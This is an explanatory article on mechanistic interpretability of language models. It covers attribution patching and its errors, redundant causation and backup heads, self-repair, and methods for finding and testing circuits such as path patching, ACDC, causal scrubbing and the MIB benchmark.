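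Even within one network, patching may not trace a fact to a single layer. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced general rules in GPT-J and found that causal effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions, but in layers 13 to 15 for particular instances of the same rules. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with a third wording. These are only a few examples, but they fit the idea that patching locates where a network processes a particular prompt, which may differ from where its weights store the fact.

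The original emphasis on the subject's last token also depends partly on the score. Meng and colleagues measured probability. Zhang and Nanda tested the same model by swapping words in the prompt. The total MLP effect at that token was 4.3 times the total at the subject's middle tokens when they measured probability, but only 1.2 times when they measured the logit difference.

### A shortcut through gradients

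A full map takes one forward pass for every component and position. For the 144 heads of the smallest GPT-2 and a prompt of 15 tokens, that is 2,160 passes. Attribution patching estimates all of these effects from the two ordinary runs and one backward pass, the calculation used in training to work out how sensitive a score is to every number in the network. If a is a component's activation in the run under study, a′ is its value in the other run, and M is the score,

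estimated effect = (gradient of M at a) · (a′ − a)

The gradient lists how fast M changes as each number in a changes. The dot means multiplying each of these slopes by the change in the corresponding number and adding up the results. This is a first-order estimate: it assumes the slopes are constant between a and a′.

Suppose a is a single number and M = 3a − a². At a = 0 the slope is 3, so the estimated effect of changing a to 2 is 6. The true effect is 6 − 4 = 2. The estimate is too high because the slope falls as a grows.

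In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that such errors come mainly from how the rest of the network responds to the change, rather than from the curve of the patched neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the neuron alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated (correlation of 0.04). A correction based on the neuron's own curve gave errors of more than 750 per cent, which was worse than making no correction.

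Their remedy adds the next term of the approximation:

corrected effect = estimated effect + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change a′ − a, and H is the table of second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change. In the example above, the extra term is ½ × 2 × (−2) × 2 = −4, which brings the estimate from 6 to the correct 2. Calculating δᵀHδ takes one more backward pass per component but doesn't require building the whole table. For large changes, Zhang and Wang split the path from a to a′ into several steps and recalculate the slope and curvature at each step.

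The tests covered models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the names task, the model has to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary.

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
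| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

The correction works well for names in two of the three models. In the third, Pythia-410M, the activations change so much that one step overshoots and more than doubles the error, but five steps reduce the error below its original level. On factual recall, the errors remain large even after five steps, so researchers studying where fact retrieval happens in a model have the most reason to check the shortcut with real patches.

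Errors of this size can change which components appear in an explanation. One GPT-2 head that detects repeated names ranked seventh by its true effect but twenty-seventh by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. The correction moved it up to twelfth.

Correcting every component would give up much of the time saved, so Zhang and Wang also use the extra term to flag estimates that may be badly off. They divide its size by the size of the first-order estimate (4/6, or 0.67, in the example above) and flag the component if the ratio exceeds a threshold. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 caught 89 per cent of the components whose estimates were off by more than half. It flagged 40 per cent of all components, and about two thirds of the flags were false alarms. For GPT-2 on the names task, correcting only the components flagged at a lower threshold of 0.1 gave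 97 per cent of the improvement from correcting them all, with 28 per cent of the computation.

Another approach uses a few real patches to correct the remaining estimates. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that a few components account for most of the error, and that each component's error is similar across prompts of the same task. The method measures those few components exactly and adds a learned correction to the others. For example, if the shortcut underestimates a head by about 0.4 on earlier prompts, the method adds 0.4 to that head's estimate on the next prompt. A new task needs new measurements because its errors may follow a different pattern.

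## Why can removing an important part change so little?

Removing a component that matters a great deal to an output can leave that output almost unchanged, because other components may do the same job or change what they do once it is gone. The simplest case is overdetermination, in which two or more causes are present and each would have been enough alone. In the OR gate, for example, when A and B are both 1, setting either one to 0 leaves the output C at 1. If a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened, then neither A nor B caused C.

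### Two rocks and one bottle

Lewis (2000), in *Causation as Influence*, calls this redundant causation. Two potential causes are present, and either alone would have been followed by the effect, so the effect depends on neither. He reserves "overdetermination" for symmetrical cases like the OR gate, where neither candidate has a stronger claim to be the cause. In the other kind, preemption, one candidate causes the effect and the other is only a backup. For example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and smashes it, and Billy's flies through the broken glass. Suzy's throw clearly broke the bottle, even though the bottle would have broken without it.

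Lewis solves this by considering small changes to each throw as well as its complete removal. If Suzy had thrown a heavier rock or aimed at the bottle's neck, the bottle would have shattered differently. The same changes to Billy's throw would have made almost no difference. Lewis calls this kind of dependence "influence", and it comes in degrees. He sets symmetrical cases aside because people disagree about whether each candidate is a cause or only the pair together is.

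Halpern and Pearl's *Causes and Explanations* gives a test that does cover symmetrical cases. To show that A = 1 caused C = 1, we look for a setting of the other variables under which changing A would change C. We then check that C is still 1 when A keeps its actual value, even if only some of the other variables take their new settings. This check rules out settings that create a dependence which played no part in the actual events. In the OR gate, we set B to 0. C then equals A, so A is a cause, and by the same reasoning so is B.

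This test sometimes counts too many things as causes. Suppose a bodyguard puts an antidote in a cup of coffee that nobody has poisoned, and the drinker survives. If there had been poison, survival would have depended on the antidote, so the test counts the antidote as a cause of survival. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) therefore lets us hold other variables only at their actual values. The antidote alone is then no longer a cause. Neither is A alone in the OR gate example, because B stays at its actual value of 1 and A then makes no difference to the output.

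| Test | C = A OR B | C = A AND B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one component | Neither is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern and Pearl | Each is a cause | Each is a cause |
| Halpern's modified version | Only A and B together are a cause | Each is a cause |

In the rock-throwing example, Halpern adds a variable for whether each rock hits the intact bottle. If we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock didn't hit it and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No choice of facts to hold fixed makes Billy's throw a cause, because Suzy's rock hits the bottle whatever he does. Researchers can run the same test on a network by removing one component while freezing its suspected backup at the value it had in the ordinary run.

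Whether A counts as a cause also depends on how finely we describe the system. Suppose the OR gate contains three neurons: one that is active when only A is on, one when only B is on, and one when both are. C is 1 if any of them is active. In the actual run, A and B are both on, so the first two neurons are at 0. If we hold them there and remove A, the third neuron switches off and C falls to 0. Under Halpern's modified test, A is now a cause by itself, although including the neurons in the description doesn't change the gate's output for any input. Whether an attention head counts as a cause may therefore also change when researchers describe the model in terms of neurons.

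### What single ablations miss

Researchers usually look for important components by ablating them one at a time. Mueller argues that this method systematically misses redundant causes. Suppose either of two neurons can raise a third neuron's activation almost to its maximum. Removing one hardly lowers that activation, so a researcher who tests them separately may dismiss both as unimportant. If networks store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, explanations based on this method will leave out the more redundant kinds more often.

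In cases of preemption, Mueller expects a search to find the active component but miss its backup. This holds only if the backup compensates for only part of the active component's removal. If the backup compensates fully, removing either component alone changes nothing, so the search misses both.

Mueller recommends activating components as well as ablating them, because activation, like denoising, can reveal either input of an OR gate. He also suggests using more varied prompts and searching over groups of components. Testing every group is impossible in practice, since even the 144 attention heads of the smallest GPT-2 form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three.

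In 2024, Mueller conceded that nobody had yet shown exact, simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components usually add together, so removing any one of them has some measurable effect, but the choice of measurement can hide it. Suppose the logit difference between two answers is −1 without two attention heads that each add 3. It is then 2 with one head and 5 with both. A researcher who records only the model's preferred answer sees no change until both heads are removed, but one who records the logit difference sees a change when either is removed.

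### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The best-documented backups in language models are in GPT-2 Small, where Kevin Wang and colleagues found them in 2022 while studying the names task. In this task, three name mover heads supply the right name. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three lowers the logit difference between the right and wrong names only from 2.57 to 2.29. Eight other heads, the backup name movers, increase their combined direct contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' individual effects.

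Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout was responsible. This technique switches off random parts of a network during training, so the network performs better if other parts can take over. But McGrath and colleagues found similar behaviour in a seven-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They named it the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off.

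They used 1,209 factual prompts and measured every layer's effect on the logit of the model's preferred token in two ways. For the direct effect, they converted the layer's own output into logits. For the total effect, they replaced that output with its values on 15 other prompts and recomputed the rest of the network. The total effect was smaller than the direct effect in most layers and on most prompts, although one might expect it to be larger, because removing a layer should also disrupt the layers that use its output.

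Later layers were making up for part of the loss. When McGrath and colleagues ablated the attention in layer 18 on one prompt, the attention in layer 20 contributed much more than before, and late MLP layers, which normally push down the preferred token, pushed it down less. These responses were strongest after ablating middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the drop in the token's logit. A middle layer with a direct effect of 2 would therefore have a total effect of only about 0.6.

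A later layer can compensate for an ablated layer in two ways. It can start to perform the ablated layer's function, which means the network has a backup. Or, if it normally cancels part of the ablated layer's output, it can stop doing so because that output is gone. McGrath and colleagues observed both, and the reduced cancellation accounted for almost all of the response at layer 23 of 32.

### Imperfect and noisy repair

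McGrath and colleagues had ablated whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. For Pythia-1B, they used a million tokens from its training data. They replaced each head's output with its output on unrelated text and calculated

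self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head's direct effect falls from 0.5 to 0 but the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Many heads in later layers showed self-repair in every model family. It was usually incomplete, and it varied greatly from token to token even for the same head. On some tokens, the other components added back more than the ablation had removed, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. For some heads with large direct effects, the size of that effect was a poor predictor of what ablation would do. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single clear explanation.

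They did identify two contributors. One is normalisation, a step in which the network divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size before converting it into logits. A head that supports the right answer often points the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller. The network then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the sizes before and after ablation,

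change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5, or −0.21, so normalisation alone offsets more than half of the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimated that normalisation offsets an average of about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect across many layers. They consider this figure rough, partly because they had to cap extreme values at 0 and 100 per cent.

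The other contributor is a small number of neurons that partly cancel what a head adds. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. In Llama-7B, the most important neuron offset at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in more than 40 per cent of the cases tested. The neurons involved varied with the text. For one head in the smaller Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

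Self-repair is puzzling because nobody ablates a model in normal use, so it is unclear why training would produce it. Rushing and Nanda suggest that many components may each act to improve the current guess at the next token. If an early head does a job, later heads that could do it have less left to do. If a researcher removes the early head, the signal that the job needs doing remains, and a later head responds to it. In support, they note that the backup name movers also copy names in ordinary text, and do so in the original task when given the main name movers' input. Other kinds of head, however, seem to have no backups.

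### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, propose one explanation for much of this behaviour. In their view, before a component is ablated, later components already respond to it in proportion to its signal, and the ablation reveals this response rather than triggering a new one. Removing a component completely tests only one altered value, so it can't distinguish a gradual response from a switch. They therefore changed the signal in steps.

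Researchers gave four models of seven to nine billion parameters pairs of statements that differed in one fact, and asked whether each statement was true or false. They found one or two "core" neurons in each model that strongly affected the verdict. Replacing these neurons' values with those from the other statement in the pair removed 53 to 57 per cent of the models' margin between the right and wrong verdicts.

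The dose, λ, says where a chosen activation v lies relative to the core neuron's values on the two statements. If m is the midpoint of those values and Δ is the value on the other statement minus the value on the current one,

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ

Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on the true statement and 2 on the false one. Then m is 4, and Δ is −4 when the model reads the true statement.

| Activation | Dose λ | Meaning |
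|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | Ordinary run |
| 4 | 0 | No signal either way |
| 2 | −1 | Signal for the opposite verdict |
| 0 | −2 | Zero ablation |

Setting the neuron to zero here sends a signal for the wrong verdict, twice as strong as the one from a false statement, rather than removing the signal. If the two values were 5 and 4, the wrong signal would be nine times as strong as the one from a false statement. The same procedure therefore disturbs different prompts by very different amounts, which might explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found.

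At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured the contribution E of a later neuron or other direction. They replaced its activation with the value it had on the opposite statement, where they had given the core the mirror-image dose, and recorded how far the margin fell. They then fitted a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is the contribution when the core gives no signal either way, and γ is how strongly the contribution follows the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction a relay if γ is positive, because it passes on the core's signal, and a counterweight if γ is negative, because it works against that signal. For one neuron in the last layer of Mistral-7B, own is −0.39 and γ is −0.40. The line gives a contribution of −0.79 in the ordinary run, −0.39 at a dose of 0, and about zero at a dose of −1. Removing the core's signal therefore halves how strongly the neuron pushes against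 the right verdict. An experimenter who saw only that the margin had fallen less than expected might conclude that the neuron had begun to support the right verdict.

Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions and found that 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights. This shows that the contribution changes with the dose, but not that it changes along a straight line, although they describe all 68 as following the law. For a better test of the line, they fitted it at doses of 1, 0 and −1 and compared its predictions with new measurements at ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91 per cent of the variation (R²) in the new results, depending on the model, and a curve with one more parameter predicted them considerably better. The response is therefore gradual and roughly linear, which is good evidence against a switch that stays off until the core fails.

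The weights alone also partly predicted how steep each direction's slope was. Directions whose input weights aligned with the core's output tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. This supports the claim that the connection exists before anyone intervenes. However, the same alignment predicted the directions' ordinary contributions about as well, so it isn't specific to repair.

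A direction with a negative slope can still support the right answer in the intact model. One direction in a Mistral attention head adds about 0.22 to the margin in the ordinary run and 0.30 when the core gives no signal, a pattern much the same as that of the backup name movers. Ahmad and colleagues also tested the names task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed the law, all with negative slopes. The equation fits both parts that oppose the right answer less when the core's signal is missing and parts that support it more, so it doesn't show which of the two a particular backup is.

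Ahmad and colleagues calculate that normalisation explains at most 4.5 per cent of the change in contribution, which seems to conflict with Rushing and Nanda's results. But this limit comes from three selected neurons in three models, and from experiments that replaced the core's signal instead of deleting it. Replacing an activation with one of similar or larger size need not shrink the residual stream, so there may be little for normalisation to amplify. Ahmad and colleagues say that the limit does not apply to deletion, which is what Rushing and Nanda studied. In a more direct comparison, Gong and colleagues deleted the name movers while holding the normalisation factors fixed. The backups kept about 80 per cent of their increase in importance, so normalisation mattered in that experiment but was not the main cause.

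The dose experiments cover one true-or-false task, with the verdict read at a single token. Ahmad and colleagues also chose directions associated with words such as "true" and "wrong", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be different elsewhere. Beyond a dose of −1, most responses level off and the linear law no longer holds. Since deleting a component can amount to a dose well beyond −1, the law often can't predict the result of an ordinary ablation.

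### Removing the main heads first

If backups become important only when something else is missing, one way to find them is to remove that something first. Gong and colleagues measure the effect of ablating each candidate head twice, once in the intact model and once with a known set of main heads already removed. The candidate's score is the increase:

score = effect with the main heads removed − effect with them present

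Each effect is the variance of the changes in the logits, with each token weighted by its original probability. For the OR gate, we can measure the change in C instead. While B is present, removing A has an effect of 0, the same as removing an irrelevant component. Once B is gone, removing A has an effect of 1, so A scores 1. Removing the irrelevant component still has no effect, so it scores 0.

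The score reflects what statisticians call an interaction, the effect of removing two parts together minus the sum of their separate effects. For the OR gate, this is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For an AND gate, where removing either part destroys the output, it is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. If the main set contains several heads, a candidate may interact with each of them, with pairs of them, and with larger groups. Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a candidate's effect on the logits equals the sum of all these interactions, so they don't have to be measured separately. For the 141 heads in GPT-2 Small other than the name movers, the method needs 284 evaluations.

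The method ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do similar damage at similar depths, gave 40 per cent, so the result depends on which heads are missing and not just on how badly the model is disrupted. However, some heads at the top of the ranking were not documented backups.

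Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers while freezing the eight documented backups at their ordinary outputs. This is in effect Halpern's test, with the backups in place of Billy's rock. The logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the name movers therefore lowers it by 0.28 if the backups can respond and by about 0.85 if they can't. McGrath and colleagues had asked whether the component that acts in the intact network is responsible, or those that compensate after ablation, and had suggested using Halpern's work to decide. By this test, the name movers helped to cause the original answer, even though removing them changes little. Freezing the eight highest-scoring heads instead lowered the logit difference by 0.90, which suggests that heads outside the documented list also compensate.

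The evidence beyond this task is weaker. Across 12 further tests in GPT-2 Small, the score had a positive rank correlation with directly measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the heads the score selected to a proposed circuit worked better than adding random heads. In five of the eight, it also worked better than adding heads already known to do a similar job, which is a harder comparison. The method also requires a known main set to remove first, so it can't be used when two components can each produce an output on their own and nobody has identified either.

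### Lesioning many combinations

A more thorough approach is to remove many combinations of components and average the results. The usual method comes from the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Researchers start with all the components removed and restore them one at a time, crediting each with the change it makes. They repeat this for every order and average each component's credit. In the OR gate, whichever component they restore first raises C from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so each gets a score of one half.

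These scores always add up to the total effect of removing everything, so they avoid the shares of 140 or 200 per cent that other methods can produce. The neuroscientists Kayson Fakhar and Claus Hilgetag analysed a small artificial network that played an arcade game this way, and found that removing one part at a time gave a biased picture of what each part contributed.

Each added component doubles the number of combinations to test. Ten components have 1,024 combinations, but the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can sample random orders instead, but 1,000 orders would still take about 144,000 forward passes for each prompt. Many of those passes would also run the network with most of its heads missing, which doesn't happen in normal use.

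Averaging also discards information. In an AND gate, the component restored last gets all the credit, so A and B score one half each, as in the OR gate. A developer who wants to disable the output needs to remove only one component of the AND gate but both components of the OR gate, and cannot tell from the scores which gate it is. The scores also don't distinguish a cause from its backup. If either throw alone would have broken the bottle, Suzy and Billy each get half the credit, although only Suzy's rock hit it.

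A component's importance therefore depends on what else is in the network. To explain why GPT-2 Small wrote "Mary" on a particular run, we should freeze the backups, which gives the name movers an effect of about 0.85. If we want to predict what the model will do after someone deletes the name movers, we should let the backups respond, and the effect is then 0.28. A developer who wanted to stop the model from copying the name at all would have to find and remove the backups as well.

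## Can a chain of steps inside a network be traced and checked?

Freezing the backup heads shows how much the name movers contribute to "Mary", but not why they copy "Mary" instead of "John". To explain that, researchers have to find the earlier heads that guide the name movers and work out what information passes between them. They call the result a circuit, meaning a subset of components and connections that carries out a particular behaviour.

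### Changing one connection

Ordinary patching can't isolate a connection, because a head's new value reaches every later component. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced path patching for this purpose. It takes four forward passes to isolate the connection from one component (the sender) to another (the receiver):

1. Run the original prompt and store its activations.
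2. Run a second prompt that lacks the information of interest, and store its activations.
3. Run the original prompt with the sender set to its value from the second prompt and all other attention heads frozen at their original values. Record the value that the receiver would now take.
4. Run the original prompt again, set only the receiver to the recorded value, and let everything after it recompute.

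Suppose a sender S is 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the second, and feeds two later heads and the output:

P = S

R = 2S + P

Y = R + 4S

On the original prompt, P is 1, R is 3 and Y is 7. Setting S to 0 and recomputing everything that depends on it lowers Y to 0. To patch only the path from S to R, we run a third pass with S at 0 and P held at 1, which gives R = 1. In the fourth pass, we return S to 1 and set R to 1, which gives Y = 5. The connection from S to R therefore accounts for 2 of Y's 7 points.

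Wang and colleagues froze the attention heads but let the MLP layers recompute, so a "direct" connection between two heads in their circuit may run through several MLPs.

### The circuit for names

Their main example was the names task, with sentences like "When Mary and John went home, John gave a book to". GPT-2 Small prefers the right name 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. For the second prompt, they filled the same sentence with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. They worked backwards from the output and found 26 attention heads in seven groups.

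| Group | Heads | Role in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token heads | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the next word, "went" |
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | Attend from the second "John" to the first and pass on its position |
| Induction heads | 4 | Attend from the second "John" to "went" and pass on the same position |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | Bring this information to the last word and steer the name movers away from "John" |
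| Name movers | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name movers | 2 | Attend to "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name movers | 8 | Raise the logit of "Mary" if the name movers are missing |

Separate tests support the labels. For example, Wang and colleagues calculated what each name mover head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five tokens the head promoted most strongly more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

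The S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, John) could influence the name movers by passing on the repeated name or the position where it first appeared. Wang and colleagues separated these two signals by replacing the heads' outputs with the outputs they produce on altered sentences. For instance, swapping "Mary" and "John" in the first half of the sentence reverses the position signal but leaves "John" as the repeated name. The table gives the logit difference after each replacement.

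| Name signal | Original position signal | Reversed position signal |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

A negative number means that the model prefers "John". A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7 per cent of the original logit difference:

logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name

Each signal counts as 1 if it is original and −1 if reversed, and an unrelated name counts as 0. Position matters more than twice as much as the name.

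The circuit leaves out the MLP layers. The model still did the task well when Wang and colleagues removed any single MLP after the first, but it failed when they removed all of them. The 26 heads therefore explain how information moves between words, but not everything the network computes.

### Three tests of a circuit

Wang and colleagues tested whether the heads form a good explanation by running the circuit alone. They replaced the activation of every attention head outside the circuit with that head's average on sentences of the same form that contain three unrelated names. This removes the information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next.

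The first test is faithfulness, which here means that the circuit does the task about as well as the whole model. The circuit's logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, or 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A circuit can be faithful and still miss half the mechanism. Suppose a network contains two separate chains of heads, each enough to produce the answer. Either chain alone passes the faithfulness test. The completeness test therefore removes the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and compares the results. If the circuit contains only one of the chains, removing that chain stops the circuit from producing the answer, while the full model still produces it through the other chain.

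The name circuit did well on this test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the sets that made the circuit and the model differ most, they found differences of up to 3.09, which is 87 per cent of the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. Other parts of the model can evidently produce much of the behaviour when certain heads are missing.

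The third test, minimality, checks whether the circuit contains unnecessary heads. A head passes if there is some set of other heads such that, once they are removed, removing that head as well changes the logit difference. All 26 heads passed, though removing some of them changed the logit difference by only about 1 per cent of its original value.

Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the backups, the negative name movers and a few weaker heads. Its logit difference was only 0.1 from the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, so it would have ranked higher on faithfulness alone. But it did much worse on completeness when they removed random sets or whole groups of heads.

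The circuit also led to a successful prediction about new sentences. If the model finds the right name by detecting which one is repeated, then repeating both names should cause errors. Adding "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the story raised the rate at which the model ranked the wrong name above the right one from 0.7 to 23 per cent. With a similar sentence about John, which repeated only the wrong name, the rate was 0.4 per cent. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit.

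### Searching automatically

Tracing a circuit by hand takes a lot of work. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts at the output and works backwards through the network's connections. It replaces what each connection carries with its value on a corrupted prompt and measures how much the output probabilities change. If the change is below a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently deletes the connection before testing the next one. The 2023 paper claims only that ACDC recovers most of the circuits researchers had found by hand, although *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), an overview of the field, says it rediscovers complete circuits.

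Because ACDC deletes connections as it goes, the result can depend on the order of the tests. If either of two connections is enough to produce the output, as in an OR gate, ACDC deletes the first one it tests because the other still works. It then keeps the second, which has become essential. Reversing the order would leave the other connection in the circuit instead.

ACDC also needs a separate run for every connection. Faster methods estimate all the effects with attribution patching, but errors in those estimates can put the wrong components in the circuit. Zhang and Wang report that their correction helped recover the known heads for the names task and for Greater-Than, in which a model has to complete a sentence with a later year than the one mentioned.

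### Scrubbing a hypothesis

Researchers can find which components matter without learning what information they carry. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research proposed in 2022, tests a hypothesis about both. Researchers replace every activation that is irrelevant under the hypothesis with its value on a randomly chosen input. They replace each relevant activation with its value on another input that should make no difference if the hypothesis is right. The hypothesis passes if the network still shows the behaviour after these replacements.

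Wang and colleagues' table contains a small version of this test. If the S-inhibition heads pass on only the position of the first "John", replacing their outputs with those from a sentence with different names in the same positions should change nothing. But the logit difference fell from 3.55 to 2.45, so position alone preserves about 69 per cent of it.

A full test makes such replacements throughout the network, treating every path from input to output separately, so that one head can send different replacement values along different paths. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, note that this is often impractical because there are so many paths. The test can also be too easy to pass. The hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows no replacements, so it always passes. To be useful, a hypothesis has to allow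 many replacements that still preserve the behaviour.

### Same circuit, different scores

Miller and colleagues retested the circuit for names and found that its faithfulness depends heavily on how the test removes the rest of the network. Cutting connections instead of whole heads raised the score substantially. Using activations from another prompt instead of averages lowered it, as did ignoring the word positions at which each head was supposed to matter. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which cut connections at specific positions, gave a median score well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did.

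A circuit's score even depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's result by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, while the circuit's are 2 and 2. The circuit's average is 80 per cent of the model's. But the circuit scores 50 per cent on the first prompt and 200 per cent on the second, and these scores average 125 per cent. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the scores from each prompt gave the circuit for names substantially higher results. They also found wide variation between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

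In another experiment, Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer built to calculate what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection carries only information about each character's position, which is the same for every input. Setting the connection to zero breaks the program, which makes it seem essential, but replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing, which makes it seem irrelevant. Three automated methods, including ACDC, had failed to recover the full circuit when researchers judged them by the zeroing standard. All three recovered it perfectly when Miller and colleagues used the replacement standard, which matched how the methods themselves removed connections.

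The circuit researchers find therefore depends on the comparison they make. Replacing activations with averages over similar sentences can show how GPT-2 Small predicts one name rather than another. Setting them to zero also tests how it predicts that the next word is a name.

### Same method, different circuits

If the method stays the same and only the prompts change, the circuit may still change. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested this on three small language models and three tasks. They used EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching for connections that averages the slope over several points between the two prompts. To compare two circuits, they calculated the Jaccard index:

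overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in at least one of them

Two circuits with 25 connections each, 18 of them shared, have 32 distinct connections in total, so their overlap is 18/32, or 0.56. Méloux and colleagues found about this much overlap on average when they drew 100 new datasets at random from the original prompts, allowing repeats. The average was 0.79 with freshly generated prompts and 0.80 with paraphrased prompts. The average for the randomly drawn datasets may be lower partly because a dataset with repeats contains fewer different prompts. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its overlap under this kind of resampling exceeds 0.8.

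Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects exactly in GPT-2 Small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half the average effect. With the faster estimates, the standard deviation often exceeded the average.

Averaging removes much of this noise. If the standard deviation is half the mean, the average over 100 prompts has a standard error of only 5 per cent of the mean. But building a circuit requires deciding whether to include each connection. With a cut-off of 0.050, a connection that scores 0.051 is included and one that scores 0.049 is left out, and a slightly different sample of prompts can reverse this. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that some core connections may stay the same while the rest of the circuit changes. Their measure would not show this because it counts all connections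 equally.

The choice of settings had larger effects. On the Greater-Than task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one version of EAP-IG produced a circuit of 28 connections and another a circuit of 10. They shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they matched the full model about equally well, giving a different answer on 19 and 20 per cent of prompts. The circuits for the names task also differed greatly, but they had at most 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts. Differences between circuits this inaccurate are weaker evidence that good circuits are unstable.

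### Comparing methods on a benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, created a benchmark so that researchers could compare methods on the same models, prompts and replacements. Its circuit tests cover the names task, arithmetic, and multiple-choice questions about colours and school science. The largest model has eight billion parameters. Instead of judging one circuit, the benchmark measures faithfulness at many sizes:

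faithfulness = (circuit − empty circuit) / (full model − empty circuit)

Each term is a logit difference, and the empty circuit is the model with everything ablated. The benchmark calculates two scores. The performance ratio is the average faithfulness across circuit sizes, where higher is better. The distance is the average gap between faithfulness and 1, so zero is best. These scores favour different circuits. Leaving out the negative name movers can raise the performance ratio because those heads make the right answer less likely, but the resulting circuit describes the model less accurately.

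*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a follow-up competition on the same benchmark. The table gives some of the distances it reports, along with results for a small network trained to do the names task with a circuit chosen in advance. For that network, the score is the chance that a method ranks a connection in the true circuit above one outside it. EAP is the basic form of attribution patching for connections.

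| Method | Distance: names, GPT-2 Small | Distance: harder science questions, Llama-3.1-8B | Known circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP, activations from a second prompt | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.81 |

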